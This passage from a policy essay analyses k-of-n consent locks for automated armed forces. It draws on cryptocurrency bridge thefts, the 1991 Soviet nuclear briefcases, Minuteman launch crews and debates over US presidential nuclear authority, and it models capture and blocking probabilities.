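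Parties can undo this division. If the president's party also controls the legislature, that party names six of the nine keyholders. Giving the legislature's three seats to the opposition would solve that problem, but an opposition that wanted to weaken the government could leave its seats empty. Five of the remaining six keyholders would then have to consent, and with p = 0.9 the lock would block 11% of valid orders. A rule that keyholders stay until their successors arrive prevents empty seats, but it gives anyone who likes the current keyholders a reason to delay replacing them.

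The power to dismiss keyholders can matter more than the power to appoint them. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon wanted to fire the special prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. A president who can replace keyholders at will can likewise keep replacing those who refuse until five agree, whoever appointed the original nine.

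Banning dismissals would leave a bribed or senile keyholder in place. It would be better to let the president suspend a keyholder immediately, but have a successor's key start working only after two months and with another institution's approval. A suspension alone could then never add a consent. Suspensions could still block a defence, so the rules should also limit how many keyholders can be suspended at once, for example to two. With two suspended, five of the remaining seven must consent, and the lock blocks 2.6% of valid orders instead of 0.09%.

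Promotions create a milder version of the same problem. A general who hopes to become chief of staff has a reason to please whoever makes that appointment. Choosing keyholders for a single long term at the end of their careers reduces this pressure, but they will be older and will probably know less about current weapons.

### Several keys in one company

The March 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge closely fits the bloc arithmetic. A bridge holds digital money on one blockchain while people use matching tokens on another. Withdrawals from Ronin's bridge needed approval from any five of nine computers, called validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, ran four of them. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis therefore needed only one more validator's approval.

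In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle, so it asked Axie DAO, a separate organization that ran another validator, for permission to sign some transactions on Axie DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The attackers used it to get the missing fifth signature and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars. Ronin's *Back to Building*, a later account by the company, traces the break-in to one employee whom the attackers had deceived with targeted messages. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw money.

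Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling out of step with the network, and it feared that they would block withdrawals. After the theft it replaced its own four validators and raised the threshold to eight. At that threshold the attacker would have needed four outside signatures instead of one, but any two validators could stop all withdrawals. This may be a good trade for a bridge, since Sky Mavis kept its own closed for about three months anyway, but it would be a terrible one for an air defence system.

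The company's other remedy suits armed force better. It planned to go from nine validators to 21, and eventually to more than a hundred. If Sky Mavis kept four of the 21 and the rest were independent, a thief with those four would need seven others under an 11-of-21 quorum. With c = 0.1, the chance of getting them is about 0.08%, compared with 41% for getting the fifth signature out of nine. But it is hard to find twelve more keyholders who share nothing important with Sky Mavis or with one another. Blockworks' *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security* quotes a statement in which Sky Mavis conceded that it had made trade-offs "while racing for mainstream adoption". A government could easily make similar trade-offs if it were rushing to field drones before a rival did.

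Harmony's Horizon bridge, which had a weaker quorum, lost about $100 million in June 2022. In The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say*, the security specialist Mudit Gupta describes it as essentially a 2-of-5 scheme in which the attacker compromised two addresses. The low threshold was probably not the only weakness. In a statement that Security Affairs reproduces, Harmony said that it had stored the keys itself, encrypting each one twice, and that no single machine could read more than one, yet the attacker decrypted several. If one intruder could reach every key, a 4-of-5 rule would have added work without adding another person to defeat. Bridge Incident Registry's *Harmony Horizon Bridge 2022 exploit* still listed the bridge as closed in June 2026.

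For a weapons lock, each keyholder's own institution should store the key and maintain the device that uses it. With nine keyholders, this means nine institutions must pay for competent security staff, and some will do the job badly. Temporary permissions need an expiry date from the start, because people forget to cancel them once the urgent need has passed.

### The same software on every desk

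Keyholders in different institutions still form a bloc if they all rely on the same faulty program. In September 2026 an attacker withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, then worth some $320 million, without stealing any keys from Liquid, a network in which 11 of 15 keyholders must agree. Narula (2026), who studies digital currencies, explains that Liquid hides the amounts people send, so its software must check mathematically that nobody has created money from nothing. Because the check is slow, the software saved earlier results to avoid repeating it. A mistake in how it saved them let the attacker get a false transaction through the check.

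The attacker then exchanged the counterfeit tokens for real bitcoin. Each signer's computer correctly confirmed that the tokens had been destroyed and that the bitcoin was going to an authorized address. Narula thinks that even 100,000 signers would not have meaningfully helped. The companies involved agree that the fault lay in the software, according to their statements in The Block's *Liquid Network attacker returns 3,400 BTC after bug fix* (2026).

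Some computers on the network ran older versions without the mistake and rejected the false transaction, so the network split in two. This suggests giving keyholders independently written software. With nine keyholders and three versions, three people on each, an error in one version can produce at most three false consents. With only two versions, at least five people must use the same one, which is enough for capture under 5-of-9. The drawback of three versions is that an error can also make one of them reject a valid order. Five of the other six keyholders would then have to consent, and they would fail to do so 11% of the time.

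Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. The same advice applies to the lock and to any system that alerts the keyholders to an attack. If all nine keyholders rely on the same AI model to judge whether a radar track is a missile, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Separate institutions can also depend on the same hidden supplier. In JFSA (2026), a study of thefts from digital-money exchanges, Japan's financial regulator singles out security problems at outsourced suppliers and asks for controls beyond protecting signing keys.

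A limit outside the quorum can catch what every keyholder has missed. SideSwap, the service that forwarded Liquid's bitcoin, later acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals. Ronin's rebuilt bridge was to require human involvement before very large withdrawals. For a drone fleet, a separate device could similarly limit how many aircraft one order can launch. This would limit the damage from a seizure, but it would also slow the defence in an invasion.

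CoinDesk reported in 2020 that, because of mismatched timers, any two of Liquid's three emergency keyholders could have taken about $8 million during a window of roughly an hour. Taking that money would normally have required eleven keyholders.

A theft from the trading service Chainflip in November 2026 is harder to interpret. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that 150 validators each held part of a key, 100 of them had to cooperate to sign, and the service changed the key every three days. An attacker still obtained a valid signature. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed, but did not publish the explanation. Even if each validator had a 10% chance of being compromised independently, the chance of 100 being compromised at once would be negligible, so there was almost certainly a common cause.

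### Threats and deception

One threat can affect many keyholders at once. A plotter might hold the families of several ministers hostage, or an enemy might bomb the building where most of the keyholders work. Threats can also block a force without harming any keyholder, as when Bosnian Serb forces took UN peacekeepers hostage to stop air strikes.

Keeping keyholders in different cities, with separate guards for them and their families, makes it harder to threaten them all at once. It also makes them harder to assemble and leaves them dependent on communications that an enemy can jam. Keeping their names secret would help against kidnappers, but then the public could not find out whether all nine belonged to the same party. A duress code looks like consent but counts as refusal. It protects a keyholder at gunpoint only if the kidnapper doesn't recognize the refusal until the keyholder is safe,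 and the kidnapper will probably recognize it when the drones fail to launch.

Deceiving keyholders is easier than kidnapping them. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that an attacker took about $280 million from Drift, a service for trading digital assets, in April 2026. The security firm BlockSec found that the attacker had used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five members of Drift's Security Council to sign away control of the service, which required only two signatures. The attacker held the signatures until everything else was ready, using a feature that stops a signed transaction from expiring. Drift changed the council's membership shortly before the theft, but Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that by the day before the theft the attacker had access to two of the new council's five signers.

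AI could make this kind of deception work on many keyholders. A program that can imitate the defence minister's voice can call all nine at once, answer each one's questions, and claim that missiles are already in the air. It could also call a help desk in the voice of a keyholder who has lost a device. Keyholders should therefore confirm requests over a second channel set up in person, and collect replacement devices in person. Their devices should show which drones an order will use, where, and for how long, and each consent should expire within minutes or hours. These steps take time, and if the enemy has jammed the second channel, cautious keyholders will refuse valid orders.

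### What thefts can show about armed force

These thefts are good evidence of how attackers assemble a quorum. Attackers got five signatures at Ronin through one break-in and one forgotten permission, and eleven at Liquid through a single programming error. A reviewer can check a weapons lock for the same weaknesses without assuming that military commanders behave like cryptocurrency companies.

The thefts are much weaker evidence of how often quorums fail. TRM Labs (2026), a company that traces stolen digital money, counted 333 incidents in 2026 up to the Liquid theft, with losses of about $1.73 billion. Many of those involved no quorum, and nobody has a comparable count of the quorums that held. Thieves can also attack from abroad and try again after a failure, so attempted thefts are probably far more common than attempts to seize an army.

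Human judgment played little part in most of the cases. The signers at Ronin and Liquid were computers that approved whatever passed their checks, whereas a human keyholder could ask why someone wanted armed drones over parliament. But human signers failed at Drift, so a system shouldn't rely too much on their judgment.

A coup would also do harm that, unlike stolen money, can't be repaid. Liquid's attackers gave back 3,400 bitcoin, and Sky Mavis promised to repay its users. And because a bridge can close for months while engineers repair it, these companies had good reason to accept a higher risk of blocking in response to capture.

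### The Soviet briefcases in August 1991

The closest case involving weapons comes from the attempted coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates testimony that prosecutors collected afterwards. Gorbachev, his defence minister Dmitri Yazov and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, each had a briefcase for authorizing a nuclear strike. At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, the KGB, the security service that ran Gorbachev's guards and telephones, cut the lines at his holiday residence. The officers with his briefcase, a hundred metres from his house, lost contact with him and with Moscow. When their commander asked what was happening, a KGB general told him it was none of his business. The next day the officers flew to Moscow with the equipment, after somebody had erased its memory.

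Accounts differ on what this did to the arsenal. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who headed the unit responsible for the briefcases, testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. If so, the KGB could block the use of Soviet nuclear weapons by cutting a telephone line. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reports that Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who investigated the plotters, thought a launch had never needed the president's approval and that the top generals of the army and the KGB controlled the weapons. The two men may have been describing different controls, since the briefcases sent authorization while other codes, held by the military, made the missiles able to fire. Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about nuclear control on September 2 and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

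Tsypkin counts Yazov and Moiseyev as supporters of the coup, which would put two of the three briefcases on the plotters' side. Moiseyev's role is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times (1991) called him a supporter, then printed a correction saying this was not established and that Gorbachev denied it. But if Tsypkin is right, spreading the briefcases across three offices gave little protection, because two of the offices belonged to the same military hierarchy.

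Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases. He also cites sources who believed that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force had agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes himself. On Tsypkin's account, people who held no briefcase protected the arsenal when the briefcase holders might not have, and an automated force would have few such people.

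Afterwards Russia's leaders apparently left the lock as it was and reorganized the services around it. Boris Yeltsin broke up the KGB and separated the president's bodyguards and communications from the rest. Vladimir Putin later returned some of the pieces to the main security service, but not those two. It would now be harder for plotters in the security service to isolate a Russian president, but the president directly controls more of the system. A quorum could avoid both dangers by having different organizations run different keyholders' guards and phone lines, so that no single service could isolate five of the nine. This arrangement would need more staff and equipment, and the separate systems would have to work together in a grave national emergency.

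### Making collusion expensive

Nine people with nothing in common can still agree to sell their consent. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a penalty would deter such a deal. The paper focuses on encrypted financial transactions, but it extends the argument to groups that sign jointly, which is much closer to a weapons lock.

In their model, any k of n people can sell the power they hold together. The sale becomes public, the sellers lose their positions, and they pay a penalty once. The group gains nothing from selling if its total penalty is at least as large as the value of everything the buyer can do with what it bought. If every member faces the same penalty d, then

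d ≥ (value of the sale to a group of m people) ÷ m

for every group size m from k to n. When larger groups gain no more than smaller ones, the smallest group is the hardest to deter, because it divides the prize among the fewest people. With a prize of 100 and k = 5, each keyholder must face a penalty of 20. Raising k to seven lowers this only to about 14.

The penalty needed to deter a sale grows much faster if the buyer can use the purchase repeatedly. Suppose five keyholders sell a release that stays useful for ten rounds, each worth 100. The group can gain 1,000, so each member needs to face a penalty of 200. If the sellers value each round 5% less than the one before, the penalty needed is 160. If investigators identify the sellers only 40% of the time, the penalty must rise from 20 to 50 for a single round, and from 200 to 500 for ten equally valued rounds.

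Plotters who succeed may never be punished, because they will control the courts. Lin and colleagues fix the penalty and the chance of detection in advance, which makes sense for a fine that software collects automatically. In a coup, both depend on whether the plotters win. Suppose the seizure succeeds with probability s, and the plotters get the prize only if it succeeds and are punished only if it fails. If each member's share of the prize is g, deterrence requires a penalty of at least g × s ÷ (1−s).

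| Chance of success | Penalty needed per keyholder, one-time prize | Penalty needed per keyholder, ten-round prize |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 22 |
| 50% | 20 | 200 |
| 90% | 180 | 1,800 |
| 99% | 1,980 | 19,800 |

A state can impose only a limited penalty on one person. If a keyholder values avoiding the worst credible penalty at 200, it deters a seizure with the one-time prize as long as the chance of success is below 91%. With the ten-round prize, the chance must be below 50%. A captured army is closer to the ten-round prize, since whoever has it can keep using it. Lin and colleagues also exclude actions that change what is possible later, as a coup is meant to do.

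The objection is therefore correct for a plot that is likely to succeed, but penalties can still prevent some plots from getting that far. The first keyholder a plotter approaches knows that four more must agree and that any of them might go to the police. The fifth, approached after four have agreed, knows that their own consent will release the force. Penalties therefore deter the first keyholder much better than the fifth. They also help deter a keyholder from selling consent to a foreign intelligence service if the keyholder will still live under the same laws afterwards.

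A penalty that the plotters cannot cancel would work better. Keyholders could deposit a large part of their wealth with a trustee abroad, who would keep it if they took part in a seizure. But few officials have enough wealth for the threat of losing it to outweigh the prize of ruling a country. The trustee's government would also gain leverage over all nine keyholders, making them a new bloc.

Severe penalties can also cause blocking. A keyholder who could go to prison for releasing drones on a false warning will want to be very sure the warning is real. The law should punish people who knowingly help a seizure and protect those who consent in good faith. However, a keyholder facing a disputed order may not trust a future court to tell the difference.

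Designers have more control over how long each release stays useful. If every consent covers one mission, and the other keyholders can replace misused keys before the next mission, the prize in the example falls from ten rounds to one and the penalty from 200 to 20. Both conditions are necessary because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a group with long-lived keys can sign again in the next round. Requiring consent for each mission also raises the risk of a block. Nine independent keyholders under a 5-of-9 rule would block a single mission about once in 1,100 times, but at least one of ten missions about once in 113 times. They would also have to be reachable ten times during a war.

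## Getting enough consents in time during an attack

Nine keyholders who would all consent within an hour cannot stop a missile that lands in ten minutes. A simple model for estimating p, the chance that a keyholder consents in time, gives each keyholder a random delay averaging τ minutes. It assumes that someone who has not yet answered is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any earlier one. Delays like this follow the exponential distribution, and the chance that a keyholder has consented within t minutes is

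p(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

With an average delay of five minutes, p is 63% at five minutes and 86% at ten. The binomial formula then gives the chance that too few of nine independent keyholders have consented in time:

| Time available | 5-of-9 fails | 6-of-9 fails | 7-of-9 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 86% | 96% | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 44% | 70% |
| 10 minutes | 0.4% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 15 minutes | 0.003% | 0.06% | 0.8% |

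A high threshold takes longer to meet because the lock has to wait for slower keyholders. When m keyholders have yet to answer, the next consent takes τ/m minutes on average. The first of nine consents arrives after about 33 seconds, the fifth after 3.7 minutes, the seventh after 6.6 minutes and the ninth after 14 minutes.

Only the ratio t/τ matters in this model, so halving the average delay helps as much as doubling the warning time. Halving the delay is probably cheaper, because a duty roster that keeps keyholders awake and beside their equipment costs much less than a new chain of radars.

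The table is optimistic because it assumes that people can consent the instant a request arrives. If everyone needs at least two minutes to check that the request is genuine and read the evidence, a 5-of-9 lock fails 62% of the time with a five-minute limit and 2% with a ten-minute limit. The table also assumes that everyone eventually consents. If one keyholder in ten never does, as in the earlier examples with p = 0.9, the failure rates without the two-minute delay are 33% and 3%.

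A short deadline hurts plotters much less, because they choose the moment and can collect consents beforehand, as the thief at Drift did. A deadline therefore lowers p without lowering c, which lowers the best threshold. With c = 0.1 and a loss ratio (β) of 100, Sah's formula gives a threshold of six if the keyholders have ten minutes and a threshold of five if they have five minutes.

Nuclear planners work with deadlines of about this length. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the record of a November 2017 hearing, Senator Ben Cardin says a Russian land-based missile has a flight time of about 30 minutes. According to Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*, a missile from a submarine in the Atlantic would reach the White House in seven or eight minutes, and the Pentagon would take up to two minutes to send out orders.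 Launch crews need up to five minutes more. If both steps took that long, only one of the eight minutes would be left for the decision, and a 5-of-9 quorum with five-minute delays would fail 99% of the time.

### Losing several keyholders at once

An enemy who knows about the lock will probably attack the keyholders too. If the opening strike kills four of the nine, a 5-of-9 quorum requires all five survivors to consent. If each survivor takes five minutes on average, there is a 52% chance that they won't all consent within ten minutes.

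| Keyholders lost in the opening strike | 5-of-9 fails within ten minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 100% |

If only one attack in ten begins with a strike that kills four keyholders, the overall failure rate is still 5.5%, about fifteen times the rate without such strikes. Almost all of the risk then comes from those attacks, so a drill on an ordinary day would reveal very little of it.

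Jamming can do the same damage without killing anyone. If it triples the average delay to fifteen minutes, too few consents arrive within ten minutes 53% of the time. Waiting longer helps more against jamming than against deaths, because jammed keyholders are still alive and their messages may get through. When four keyholders are dead and each survivor has a 10% chance of refusing or being out of reach for good, the lock fails 41% of the time however long everyone waits.

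### How Minuteman crews vote

The United States designed the quorum for Minuteman, its land-based nuclear missile, to survive this kind of attack. Each squadron has five underground launch control centres and 50 missile silos spread over a wide area, as Adkins explains in *ICBM Command and Control*. Buried cables let any centre command any silo in the squadron. Every point on the network repeats each command it receives, so commands can usually still reach the silos if a cable is cut.

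Two officers staff each centre. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes what they would have done at Delta One, a centre that is now a historic site. A coded message arrives over a loudspeaker, and the officers check that it is authentic. They unlock a safe and take out two keys. Each officer puts a key into a separate console, and they read the codes aloud to each other. Then they turn their keys at the same moment. The launch switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.

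Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that launching a missile takes one vote from each of two separate crews. Somebody must first enable the missile with a code, a step an officer compares to cocking a pistol. If one centre tries to inhibit an authorized launch, several others can override it. An airborne command post can also cast the second vote, and in one mode the aircraft can launch the missiles even if an enemy has compromised every crew on the ground.

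A squadron is therefore roughly a 2-of-5 quorum of centres, and the low threshold makes it hard to disable. If an attack leaves each centre with a 50% chance of being able to vote, 2-of-5 fails 19% of the time, 3-of-5 fails 50% of the time, and 5-of-5 fails 97% of the time. If an aircraft can supply one of the two votes, only one centre needs to survive, and the failure rate falls to 3%.

The pairing of officers matters as much as the number of votes. Launching takes four officers in two complete pairs, each pair at its own centre. If any four of the squadron's ten officers on duty could launch, and each had a 10% chance of being captured, a plotter would have at least four of them 1.3% of the time. Requiring complete pairs reduces that to 0.1%. Pairing also makes a launch more likely to be blocked, because one missing officer prevents a whole centre from voting. If each officer is 90% reliable,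 too few centres vote 0.55% of the time, whereas fewer than four of the ten officers would be available only 0.0009% of the time.

The crews' votes confirm that a launch order is genuine and carry it out. The crews don't decide whether to start a nuclear war, a decision for which a threshold of two out of five would be reckless. According to *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), a military command centre, normally the Pentagon's war room, sends the authentication and unlock codes with the launch order. Two rogue crews would lack these codes and so should be unable to launch, although a former launch officer has claimed that Minuteman's unlock code was all zeros for years.

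An automated force may have no crews. Minuteman's low threshold could work well for the computers that relay an order to a drone fleet, since a system of five relays would be hard to disable if any two could pass on the order. It is a bad model for the keyholders because they authorize the use of force, as the president does in the nuclear system.

### One president with one key

The United States has k = 1 for the decision to use nuclear weapons. The president may consult anyone, including the secretary of defense and the generals, but needs nobody's agreement. Another official must confirm the president's identity but has no say in whether the order is wise. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Tom Udall pointed out that an Air Force rule requires two people wherever one person could otherwise launch a nuclear weapon, and that the president is the only exception in the chain of command.

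Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021) gives speed as the main reason the president needs no one else's consent to launch, since a president who hesitates may lose missiles on the ground. But a quorum can be more likely than a single keyholder to answer in time. One person with an average delay of five minutes fails to answer within ten minutes 14% of the time, while a 5-of-9 quorum of equally slow people fails 0.4% of the time. The president can answer quickly because a military aide with the launch codes stays close by and a permanent staff keeps the communications working. The same support would make other keyholders faster, though supplying it to nine people would cost much more.

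Even with this support, the president may not manage to decide. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who had watched many exercises, writes that officials have only a few minutes to identify the attack, connect the president, verify his identity, and brief him on the enemy's intentions and the likely casualties of each response. Winnefeld thinks the president is quite likely to be unsure whether the attack is real. If the president is killed before acting, getting an order from a successor in time will be very hard.

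War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that almost all other nuclear states claim to have some version of a two-person rule, and that many give a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff an important role in the decision. The details are often unclear, so these rules are weak evidence that two people can decide quickly. But they do suggest that a government with nuclear weapons doesn't have to set k = 1.

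### Adding officials to the decision

People tend to worry more or less about sole authority depending on how much they worry about the current president. Near the end of Nixon's presidency, his secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, asked military officers to check with him before acting on certain orders. This was an improvised 2-of-2 quorum with doubtful legal force, and nobody knows whether the officers would have followed it.

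In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggest that the secretary of defense certify that a launch order comes from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. Each official could name a designee. The requirement would not apply when the country was under attack. Betts and Waxman wanted to prevent a rash first strike, but they also worried that officers might refuse a proper order because it looked irrational. The two certifications would give a commander less reason to hesitate. The extra officials would also help catch a false order from a hacker or a rogue aide.

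The designees make a large difference to speed. If the president and both officials each have an average delay of five minutes, and all three must answer in person, the chance of missing a ten-minute deadline is 35%. If either the official or one equally quick designee can give each certificate, the chance falls to 17%, only three percentage points more than for the president alone. Having designees could also help a plotter, who would have two people to approach for each certificate.

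At the hearing, held five days before Betts and Waxman published their proposal, Udall asked whether a second official, such as the vice president, should have to approve a first strike. All three witnesses were wary. According to the transcript hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the former Pentagon official Brian McKeon doubted it was wise to dilute the president's authority as commander in chief. Feaver expected constitutional problems and warned against any law that weakened deterrence. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, agreed with both.

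Feaver also drew a distinction useful for any quorum. In one case, the military wakes the president because sensors have detected an attack, and the president alone must decide within minutes. In the other, the president wakes the military and demands a strike. That order needs the cooperation of many people, who would ask what had happened and why. Blair was less reassured. He thought a president who ordered an existing strike plan against an acknowledged adversary could well succeed, because the system's designers meant it to speed up such orders, not block them.

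Kehler testified that he would have refused an illegal order and paused over one that had skipped the normal process. When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly. McKeon said the president would probably tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to comply and, if that failed, would replace one of them. He added that this would be a constitutional crisis.

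A serious weakness of the Betts and Waxman plan is that the president can replace either certifying official for refusing. This matters most for the decisions the plan is meant to cover, because a president who wants to start a war next week has time to find a more agreeable attorney general. A president who had only ten minutes to decide would not have time to replace anyone.

Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist, objects to requiring the extra officials' consent because it would delay a launch. In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019), she argues that an enemy who doubts that the United States can respond promptly may be tempted to attack, and that allies who share the doubt may build their own nuclear weapons. She proposes that the defence and legal officials discuss possible uses of force with Congress in peacetime, and that the launch order be left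 to the president.

This is a strong argument against waiting for 535 legislators to vote. It is weaker against waiting for two officials with designees, and weaker still because Betts and Waxman exempt a response to an attack. It still applies when nothing has been launched but minutes matter, as in McKeon's example of several missiles on their launchpads and good intelligence that the enemy is about to fire them at the United States.

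If responses to an attack are exempt from the quorum, somebody must decide whether the exemption applies. A president who makes that decision alone can avoid the quorum by declaring that an attack has begun. Kehler conceded that warning of an imminent attack had no precise definition. The proposals also differ on which attacks qualify. Betts and Waxman's *The President and the Bomb* (2018) exempts only a response to a nuclear attack, while the legal survey *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes a broader category that includes chemical or biological attacks and conventional attacks that threaten the state's existence.

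NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the secretary of defense be required to approve every pre-planned nuclear option in advance, after a full legal review and consultation with other senior officials. This adds no delay in a crisis. But the secretary would be approving a plan without knowing when a president might use it, so the approval is little evidence that a particular strike is justified.

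Congress has enacted none of these checks. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, the House speaker and the country's top general discussed the president's control of nuclear weapons. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 20* (2022) noted that more than a year later there was still no statute. In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which goes further than Betts and Waxman by requiring Congress to authorize a first strike. He later drafted it as an amendment to the defence bill. The latest action that wtfvote.us lists for the House version is its referral to two committees.

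The war with Iran has revived the argument. Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war had increased the risk of an unwise nuclear order. In October 2026 more than 200 groups asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams. Back from the Brink, one of the organizers, cited what it called repeated threats by President Trump to use nuclear weapons there after the midterm elections.

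### Consent given in advance

Predelegation avoids the delay by having the person who normally authorizes force consent before the emergency, on stated conditions. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe how President Dwight Eisenhower did this. Instructions based on an authorization he gave in May 1957 allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances when there was clearly no time for the president, or someone empowered to act for him, to decide. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and told his secretary of defense to brief the commanders so that they understood the letter and spirit of them.

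His reasons resemble those for worrying about a quorum. A surprise attack could kill the president or cut his communications, and commanders under attack could lose their weapons while they waited. The legal line of succession was slow, and few people in it knew enough to manage a nuclear war. If command passed automatically down the military hierarchy, several people could end up acting as president while communications failed and recovered. Predelegation was also nearly free, while a communications network that could survive any attack was probably unaffordable.

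Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as losing all contact with Washington. Counting the president, any one of eight people could start a nuclear war, and only the commanders' integrity kept them to those conditions. To act without Washington, a commander needed everything required to give a convincing order, and could therefore make an unauthorized order look valid to everyone below. If a plotter approached all eight people and had a 1% chance of gaining control of each, the plotter would have about an 8% chance of gaining control of at least one.

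Honest commanders could also attack when civilian leaders might prefer to wait. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led the US bomber force, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. Instructions can also be too crude for the crisis that happens. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers proposed changing a plan that provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. The change would let commanders respond against only one of the two countries and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

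In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements. Whether any still exist is secret.

When delegated authority takes effect also matters. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues in an essay on nuclear command that states that delegate early in a crisis risk unintended nuclear use, even if neither side has crossed a recognized red line. Delegating early protects against a surprise strike on the leadership, but it lets more people use the weapons while the two governments may still be negotiating and local commanders may be misreading each other's movements. Waiting avoids much of this risk, but the leadership may be struck before it delegates.

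For a drone fleet, a designer could write the conditions into the lock instead of trusting a commander to respect them. The authority might start only after several independent sensors report an attack, and cover only one area for one hour. This would stop a commander from acting without any warning of an attack, but an attacker who could fake the sensor reports would no longer need to capture any keyholder.

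### Substitutes, dispersal and delay

Designers can also keep the decision with a quorum and make the quorum faster or harder to destroy. They can, for example, name a substitute for each keyholder and let either person give that seat's single consent. If the two people respond independently, with delays averaging five minutes each, the chance that the seat has answered within five minutes is 86%. One person alone would need ten minutes to reach the same chance. For a 5-of-9 lock, the chance of not having enough consents at five minutes drops from 20% to 0.4%.

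But substitutes also make it easier to capture a quorum, because a plotter needs only one person from each pair. If each person has a 10% chance of being captured, each seat has a 19% chance, and the chance of capturing a 5-of-9 quorum rises from 0.09% to 1.6%. Raising the threshold recovers much of the lost protection. With β = 100 and a five-minute deadline, the best lock without substitutes is 5-of-9, with an expected loss per emergency of 0.29 of a blocked defence. With substitutes, the best lock is 7-of-9, and the expected loss falls to 0.13.

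The substitutes' keys could instead start working only when the principals are out of contact. Plotters would then have fewer keyholders to choose from in normal times, but confirming that a principal is out of contact takes minutes. An enemy could also activate a chosen substitute's key by isolating the principal, as the KGB isolated Gorbachev.

Dispersing keyholders makes it less likely that one strike will kill several of them. In the earlier example, one attack in ten killed four keyholders, and the lock failed 5.5% of the time at ten minutes. If spreading the nine keyholders across the country makes their deaths independent without changing the average number of deaths, the failure rate falls to 1.1%. But if the longer and more exposed communications also raise the average delay from five minutes to seven, the failure rate rises to 7%, which is worse than without dispersal. Good communication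 links are therefore more important for dispersed keyholders than deep bunkers.

Winnefeld proposes slowing down the nuclear response, an approach he calls "decide under attack". When warning arrives, the president could order retaliation that begins only after a few hours, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any land-based missiles that survive. If the warning proves false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack is real and the president dies, the forces would carry out the order. Winnefeld would keep the option of an immediate launch for a president who is certain.

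This reduces the pressure that produces both errors, because a president who is unsure no longer has to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles that cannot be recalled. The remaining danger is that the president gives a conditional order after a false alarm, and then the president or the command system is lost before anyone can cancel it. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely, but it would be more likely if an attacker could both fake a warning and cut the president's communications.

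If nine keyholders had an hour or more to answer, slow answers would hardly matter. Refusals, deaths and broken links would be the main causes of blocking, so the lock could have a higher threshold than one designed for ten minutes. Waiting that long works only if enough of the force survives the first strike, and it cannot help an interceptor, which must act before the missile lands.

### Which uses need an answer in minutes

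An automated force has many uses, and only some of them have a deadline that a quorum cannot meet.

| Use | Time to decide | Consent that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles or attack drones | Seconds to minutes | Given in advance, for targets in flight only |
| Stopping a sudden ground invasion | Minutes to hours | A quorum with substitutes |
| Retaliating with forces that survived an attack | Hours | A full quorum, with power to recall |
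| Deploying armed machines among the country's own people | Hours to days | A full quorum, with time for a court to intervene |

Asking nine people about each incoming drone would take far too long. Keyholders could instead approve air defence for a period, such as a day, and renew the approval well before it expires. Almost all of them could then respond in time, because there would be several hours to collect five consents. Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegating nuclear weapons was much stronger for air defence missiles than for offensive ones, because defensive weapons have very little time to work and their misuse may do less harm. Misusing defensive weapons could still do great harm. The nuclear-armed air defence missiles would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, and Eisenhower was troubled by giving officers advance permission for something that directly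 threatened an ally. An automated air defence could also shoot down an airliner.

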